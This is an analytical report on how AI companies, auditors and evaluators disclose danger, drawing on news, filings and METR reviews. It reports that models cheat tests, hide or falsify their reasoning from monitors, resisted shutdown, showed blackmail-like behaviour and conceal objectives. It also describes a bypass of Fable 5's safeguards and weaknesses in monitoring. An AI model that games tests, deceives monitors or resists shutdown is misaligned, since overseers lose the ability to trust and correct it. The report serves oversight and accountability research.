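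These results depend on several assumptions. Advanced companies must lose more when a rival speeds up. If their lead were so large that nobody could catch up, a warning would discourage the rival, and the advanced companies would have more reason to issue one. The belief stays at exactly 40 percent because there is one rival with one threshold. With many rivals whose costs differ, a subsidy would raise the belief somewhat, though by less than if none of them reacted. The private channel must not leak. Finally, the warning must reveal only the danger, whereas Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview included test scores that any competitor could read.

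Nobody has measured the quantities in the model, and Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Some evidence suggests that companies react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI has said it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In that case, however, OpenAI was competing for a mathematical result, not responding to a safety warning.

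If the model is roughly right, the companies furthest ahead are the least likely to warn the public when they have proof of danger. With a reward of 1.4, 63 percent of the companies that have proof and say nothing are advanced, compared with 40 percent of those that warn. Unlike the buyers in Grossman's example, who forced the seller of apples to speak, sceptical listeners cannot force these companies to speak, because a silent company may have found nothing.

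### Employees who doubt that new models can be released

Sources told Mills that in November 2026 many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and better models find better ways to cheat. Researchers used to catch cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

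Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, the spokespeople do not dispute that employees have these doubts.

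The article is better evidence about what some employees believe than about the models. More than two dozen sources is a large number for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources may work elsewhere. The sources were anonymous, and the article includes no test results that outsiders could examine. It appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a story about models too powerful to release might have pleased some investors and frightened others.

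The companies may not have been hiding the problem. Anthropic's head of alignment research had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", and Altman had endorsed industry-wide limits proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist. But the public lacked details, such as how often a model hides its reasoning, in which tests, and whether the safeguards caught it. METR saw some unpublished material of this kind when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, and the review lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring.

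A company that withholds a model gives up sales. It may do so out of concern for safety, or to use the model for its own research without letting competitors study it. Whatever the reason, customers would not discover the model's failures, outside researchers could not repeat the company's tests, and without a release, the company might not publish a system card. If the employees are right and companies keep their strongest models internal, outsiders will have less evidence about the most dangerous systems than about the ones on sale.

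## What AI companies told investors, customers and governments

A company that describes the same danger differently to investors, customers and officials may be telling each audience what it wants to hear. Or the company may have learned something between statements, so a fair comparison needs the date and exact wording of each statement.

### The prospectus

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the company's lawyers would describe human extinction to people buying its shares. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus that American companies must file with the securities regulator before they first sell shares to the public. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company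 that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards.

Anthropic had talked about extinction for years with little consequence, as The State of AI, a news site, points out, but a prospectus exposes a company to lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the prospectus misstates an important fact or leaves out one they needed to avoid being misled, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The regulator does not check the contents for them, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

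This liability encourages companies to list many risks. Suppose that leaving out a risk would expose a company to a $10 billion lawsuit if the risk came true. Even if the chance of that is one in 10,000, the omission has an expected cost of $1 million, far more than a lawyer charges to add a paragraph. The law also discourages overstating risks much less than understating them. People who bought shares can sue over a danger that the company hid, but someone scared off by an exaggerated warning bought no shares and has no loss to recover.

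*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 pages, or 28 percent, of Anthropic's 335-page document for investors. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI, used 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15 percent. Page count is a poor measure of danger because Anthropic's 93 pages also cover staff who might leave, scarce computing power, local opposition to data centres and dependence on a few large customers.

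The phrase about existential risk is weak evidence too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. After that, Anthropic's lawyers could hardly leave the subject out of the filing, whether or not he was right.

Statements about what has already happened are more informative, because a court could find them false. Anthropic wrote that people "have been" able to get around its safeguards, and that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes admissions that, during testing, models tried to resist shutdown and showed "behavior resembling blackmail". Nolan adds that the models have become better at concealing their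 objectives, so it may become harder for Anthropic to measure whether they are safe.

Anthropic offered investors less reassurance than it had given customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a June post, described the model's safeguards as the strongest the company had ever applied. In October, Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "may fail to operate as intended". Both statements can be true, since the strongest safeguards yet may still fail, but they would give customers and investors different impressions.

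Readers disagreed about whether the filing was alarming. Nolan called it "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies, concluded in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He objected that the filing mentions extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

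Nolan compared Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while Mowshowitz compared the prospectus with what Anthropic says elsewhere. In September, for example, Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The prospectus's sentence about existential risk gives no date or probability, and the phrase "concerns have been raised" doesn't reveal that the chief executive shares them.

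Mowshowitz's comparison is the better guide to incentives because it shows the same speaker addressing different audiences. It suggests that Anthropic thought investors would prefer a calmer tone, which counts somewhat against the theory that it talks about extinction to impress them. But lawyers tend to write calmly anyway, and a personal guess of 10 to 25 percent would be hard to defend in court. The filing includes a good deal of embarrassing evidence, so any threat deflation was in its tone.

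### Forecasts of job losses

Anthropic and OpenAI both softened their predictions about jobs in the months before their planned share sales. On 26 May, Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, linked the change to the share sales. A month later, Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) made the same link and also pointed to growing public hostility to AI.

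The original forecasts of AI job losses were narrower than many retellings. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment as high as 20 percent. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* describes him as saying that half of all white-collar jobs were at risk, which makes his later retreat look larger than it was. Altman said in June 2025 that entire categories of jobs could vanish.

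Amodei changed his emphasis on 5 May 2026, at an Anthropic financial services event where he shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Fortune (2026) reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of something when it becomes cheaper to produce. He argued that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent can make each worker several times as productive and create new demand for labour. Later that month Altman told the head of an Australian bank, "I'm delighted to be wrong about this." He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then.

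Some evidence had changed in the meantime. If AI removed half of all entry-level office jobs at an even pace over five years, a tenth would disappear in the first year, which would be a million jobs even if the United States had only 10 million of them. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had eliminated a net 16,000 American jobs a month over the past year, or about 190,000 in total, according to *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Ramp and Revelio Labs studied almost 22,000 American companies and found that the heaviest spenders on AI were also hiring.

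This evidence is mixed. Growing companies can afford more AI, so the Ramp study does not show that AI created the jobs. Goldman found that young and entry-level workers bore most of the losses, as Amodei had predicted. His forecast runs to 2030, and a first year with little change is weak evidence about whether jobs will fall sharply in the fourth. Altman had more reason to back away from his forecast, since he had expected large effects by then.

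The share sales explain less than their timing suggests, because executives at Amazon and Meta, which have been publicly traded for over a decade, also changed what they said about jobs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in 2025 that AI would shrink his workforce, but by February 2026 he was talking about the jobs it could create. While Meta was laying off 8,000 people, Mark Zuckerberg said AI should in theory lead to more jobs. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the proportion of chief executives who expected AI investment to cause large job cuts fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026.

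凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, quotes two explanations from the MIT economist David Autor for the executives' change in attitude. They may have noticed that the labour market was not collapsing, or realised that it is bad business to say your great new product will destroy the economy. The second explanation would also cover executives whose companies were already public.

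As the share sale approached, Amodei said less about unemployment but more about catastrophe, including the September warning about the internet, so a general wish to calm investors does not explain his record well. He may have thought that talk of job losses would upset the employers who buy Claude more than talk of extinction would. The setting may also have mattered, since he changed his tone at a press briefing on financial services, with the head of a large bank beside him. But in a June essay he wrote that lasting job losses remained possible, and that he had issued his warnings to give policymakers and businesses time to adapt. Amodei therefore seems to have changed his emphasis more than his forecast, whereas Altman admitted an error.

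### Google DeepMind on AI that builds AI

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its progress within two months. In October 2026 it reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. An internal index of its models' capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

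In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) linked his remark to the pace of the company's launches, which had reached four models in seven weeks.

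The first account would reassure people who fear that AI progress will soon get out of control, and the second would impress people choosing between Google and its competitors. But the two may describe different things. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and AI halves it. The whole project then takes 90 percent as long, which makes it about 11 percent faster. An engineer whose coding time was halved could honestly call AI a major help, while an index of capabilities would barely change. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster.

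Something may also have actually changed in November, since two of the four models came out after the October report. If Google DeepMind repeated its October measurements on the newer models, outsiders could tell whether its progress had sped up or whether the company had only started describing it as faster.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government forced the company to withdraw both because officials believed the model was dangerous.

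The complaint came from Amazon, which develops its own AI models and also had a financial stake in Anthropic. It had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to the Miami Herald. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, according to sources cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Jassy mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials urged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, but the government acted only against Anthropic.

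Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Axios did not name them, so outsiders cannot weigh their interests. If they were passing on Amazon's finding, their calls were not independent evidence of danger.

The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down the models and did not explain the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without government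 approval. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and the flaws it exposed minor. The company later reported that all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration that Amazon's researchers had obtained. Anthropic ran those tests while trying to get its products back on sale, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them because the other models were publicly available.

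Security professionals mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the model had done what defenders need it to do. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 others, from companies including Google, Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter calling for an end to the order. Google competes with Anthropic but is also one of its investors and cloud suppliers, so its employees had commercial reasons both to support Anthropic and to oppose it.

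The signers also had a reason to play down the danger, since many wanted the models for their own work. They wrote that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". For exploits, this conflicts with tests by AISI and Epoch AI, which found Mythos Preview well ahead of other models. The letter's claim is better supported for the particular weakness Amazon found, which did not unlock those abilities.

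Anthropic's emphasis had shifted since the spring. In April it had told the public that Mythos Preview was too capable for general release. In its 12 June statement it argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". The claims are consistent, because the first is about capability and the second is about the risk that remains after safeguards. Officials seem to have remembered the first claim, since one told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set.

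The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. This ended an 18-day standoff, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

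In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often, much as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. It also promised the government early access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for rating how serious such a bypass is. The scale would consider how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion.

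Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for July to September as $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous three months. That implies about $127 million a day from April to June. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have brought in a tenth of this, Anthropic lost roughly $230 million in sales during the 18 days without them. The one-tenth share is invented, and customers who switched to Anthropic's other models would have reduced the loss.

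The order may also have helped the company. A government had in effect certified that Anthropic's models were more powerful than anyone else's, five months before investors bought $81 billion of its shares. But Anthropic could not have counted on this benefit in June. Herrera and Nolan described the controls as an existential threat to its business at the time, and nobody knew how long they would last.

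It is also unclear how much of this happened because Anthropic seemed dangerous and how much because the administration disliked the company. In February the administration had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, because Anthropic would not let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Officials had also lost trust in the company after it gave about 50 more organisations approval to access Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm that they suspected of ties to China. A source quoted by The Decoder suggested that the bad relationship mattered more than the security risk, but Sacks denied that the dispute with the military played a part.

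Amazon's motives are just as hard to judge. As a competitor it could gain from Anthropic's trouble, but as an investor and supplier it stood to lose a great deal, which makes its concern more credible. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls. If he did not, he was not knowingly sacrificing anything, so his warning was closer to cheap talk than to a costly signal.

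After June, any company that called its own model exceptionally dangerous knew that officials might believe it and restrict the model. Anthropic's September warnings therefore deserve somewhat more weight than its April warnings, which came before the government had ever restricted a model in this way. The risk of restriction also gives companies more reason not to disclose real dangers they find.

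### The accusation on the eve of the share sale

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to unilateral pauses. By 24 November, the center had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

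The signers ranged from safety researchers, who might want Anthropic to stop developing AI, to people who favour faster AI development and might only want the company to stop lecturing others. They may not have meant the same thing by "unsafe", so the number of signatures is weak evidence for any single criticism. The organisers campaign on AI risk and chose a day when reporters were already writing about Anthropic, but neither fact refutes what they said.

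Max Tegmark, a physicist and campaigner who signed the statement, wrote that in private Anthropic's leaders "are pedal to the metal" on self-improvement and boast about it to investors. Part of this accusation is easy to check because the company's prospectus is public. Mowshowitz's reading of it largely matches Tegmark's claim. He describes self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that AI might advance faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard new models.

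The plan and the warning are consistent. Someone can believe that a race is dangerous and also that dropping out would only leave it to less careful competitors, which is roughly Anthropic's position. But the argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and it would justify almost any speed as long as a rival was close behind.

In a speech at the opening of trading on 19 November, Amodei promised to pace Anthropic's work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and will stay under human control, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic committed in the prospectus to bring in outside evaluators whatever other companies did, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Anthropic thus made the firmer promise in the speech, where it ran less legal risk. Investors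 who sue over a speech generally have to prove that the speaker meant to mislead them or was reckless, which is a harder test than the one for a prospectus.

Outside shareholders cannot vote to hold Anthropic to either version. A single special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. This protects the company from investors who want it to hurry. It also leaves the founders, the trust and the employees to decide when a model is safe enough. According to Mowshowitz, the employees can overrule the trust if they side with the founders.

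## Auditors, disclosure laws and whistleblowers

People who cannot inspect an AI model can learn about it from an auditor who can, from documents the company must publish by law, or from an employee who speaks out. Auditors and employees may suffer for contradicting the company, so their reassurances are most credible when they would have little to lose by contradicting it.

### Who pays the checker

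Some of the best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, India, which required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement at 473 factories, which were randomly divided into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, a lottery assigned each factory its auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and engineers later repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

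Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

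By a rough calculation from these figures, passing an audit was weak evidence that a factory met the particulate limit. Of every 100 factories, 41 met the limit. If auditors never failed a factory that met it, they passed all 41 of those and 52 of the 59 that exceeded it. A factory that met the limit was then only about 1.1 times as likely to pass as one that exceeded it, so a pass raised the chance that a factory met the limit from 41 percent to 44 percent. If the new system cut the number of factories that passed despite exceeding the limit by 80 percent, to about ten, the ratio would be 5.7 and a pass would raise the chance to 80 percent.

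The factories under the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, although the legal limits had not changed. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The trial changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the repeat checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

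Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, offer evidence from a richer and better-known market. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match. The increase was in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit.

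That study shows that payment changed the ratings, but not which ratings were accurate. John Griffin and Dragon Tang came closer to testing accuracy in a 2012 study of 916 collateralised debt obligations, the packages of loans that caused heavy losses in the 2008 financial crisis. They found that a leading agency had often adjusted its own model's results in the issuers' favour, and that the packages with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades.

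Competition among credit rating agencies doesn't always improve ratings, and it seems to help more when the new agency isn't paid by the companies it rates. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. An issuer with three agencies to choose from can hire the most lenient. But Han Xia found in 2014 that after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering a company, Standard & Poor's ratings of that company became more responsive to its credit risk.

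An AI company that picks its evaluator from several candidates is in the bond issuer's position. Gujarat's solution would be hard to copy in full, because the state had many interchangeable auditors, standard instruments and a numerical limit. Only a handful of groups can test a frontier model for deception, and they disagree about how to do it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Still, companies could pay into a common fund, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests.

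In September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint organisation to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. The authority is funded by fees from the brokers it supervises, but they cannot choose a more lenient examiner, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. AI companies designing their own version might fund it the same way without giving it the power to fine them.

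### How evaluators get access to a model

Several of the best-known AI evaluators take no fee from the companies they examine. METR relies on donations. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is accepting no payment for its current work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. These groups still need access, and the company decides which models they see, for how long, and under what conditions. An evaluator can't do the job without access, so the threat to withdraw it could work much like the threat to withdraw a fee.

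Some critics think the ties are closer than that. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

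METR's funding may bias it in the opposite direction, since people who donate to a group that studies AI danger probably worry about that danger. If so, METR has some reason to find danger and some reason to be lenient with its friends, and outsiders can't tell which is stronger. The objection about authority is harder to answer because it would apply even if METR were perfectly impartial.

Evaluators have at times obtained better terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their operators. It states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The companies had no right to approve the report. But they had volunteered, and METR did not present the exercise as a robust way of holding them to account.

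Taxpayers fund government evaluators, so companies don't pay for the tests, but the secrecy remains. On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that the companies may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so officials can measure how dangerous the models are without them. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration was withholding its wider voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which annoyed smaller developers. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, asked the president to publish it. Officials testing under secret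 rules may learn whether a company's warning is accurate, but the public learns only what the officials or the company choose to announce.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its own models and has let METR review parts of them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

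Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It came to agree with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A reader who saw only the two verdicts would have thought METR had confirmed Anthropic's argument. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version, so the review probably improved the report.

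Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report also disclosed that filters against help with biological weapons had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months. This embarrassing admission makes the report harder to dismiss as an advertisement.

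Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on several judgements. The company thought its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It also thought monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if something did go wrong. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

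Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

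It matters why a company and an outside reviewer agree that a model's risk is low, because limited capability is the reason most likely to stop holding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company sees a 2 percent chance that its model is severely misaligned, and a 1 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 5,000. A reviewer who thinks the evidence leaves a 20 percent chance of misalignment gets 1 in 500, and both might call their figure low. If a later model would succeed 30 percent of the time, the company's figure rises to 0.6 percent and the reviewer's to 6 percent. The two can therefore agree about today's model while disagreeing tenfold about the chance of misalignment, which will matter more for the next one.

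The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not inspect the models or the company's records for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. METR changed some wording after feedback from the company but none of its conclusions. Anthropic let such a critical review appear, which counts in its favour. But when companies can veto reviews, the published ones are less informative as a group. If half of all reviews were harsh and companies blocked half of those, only a third of the published ones would be harsh, and readers would think better of the companies than they should.

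The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. On that point the public report fits the definition of threat deflation, since it made the safeguards look better than Anthropic's own evidence supported. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, such as to avoid revealing the gaps to attackers. METR also accepted the overall rating of "low", so the omission affected how strong the monitoring looked more than it affected the overall conclusion.

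METR got far more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, including a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That concern is plausible, but Anthropic could use it to justify redacting nearly anything interesting about its research.

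METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say where redactions had affected them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In Milgrom's theory of disclosure, sceptical buyers can force a seller to reveal everything only if they know that something is missing. METR's assessment partly meets this condition because readers know what kind of evidence is missing, though not which conclusions that evidence supports. Seeing the evidence might have resolved little, since METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of it.

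The greater access led to a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public can compare the two conclusions but has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

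### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the companies promised to go further and let evaluators work inside their offices. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside teams, who would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them.

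More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton, soon signed a letter on what such a scheme would need. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, do no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It asks companies to allow redactions only temporarily and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. It also asks that evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do similar work, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their report is unflattering. Many of the signers run evaluation groups that would gain work from the plan, but their conditions would make it harder for them to sell a favourable verdict.

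OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with METR, Transluce, the safety lab Apollo Research, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

The access falls short of what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access." Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve each staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry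 it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the pledge.

Apollo Research has a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

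| Evaluation | What the evaluators could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal version of one risk report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | A private report and extensive internal data | Redacted most of the key evidence; METR could say so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff, for four months | Can request redactions; must confirm employees' statements that Apollo cannot establish itself |
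| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |

The last restriction on Transluce, that its public report can cover only released models, could matter most. Its team will also see at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house. If a company's most dangerous models are the ones it uses only in-house, the public will get an independent account of only the safer ones. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but outsiders will not know what the committee read.

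Goodfire's role raises the older question of who pays the evaluator. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like a contract job for OpenAI, since it will mainly help the company's researchers debug their training runs. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm that turned down that much money is not desperate to please OpenAI, but an evaluator that OpenAI might one day buy lacks the independence the open letter demands.

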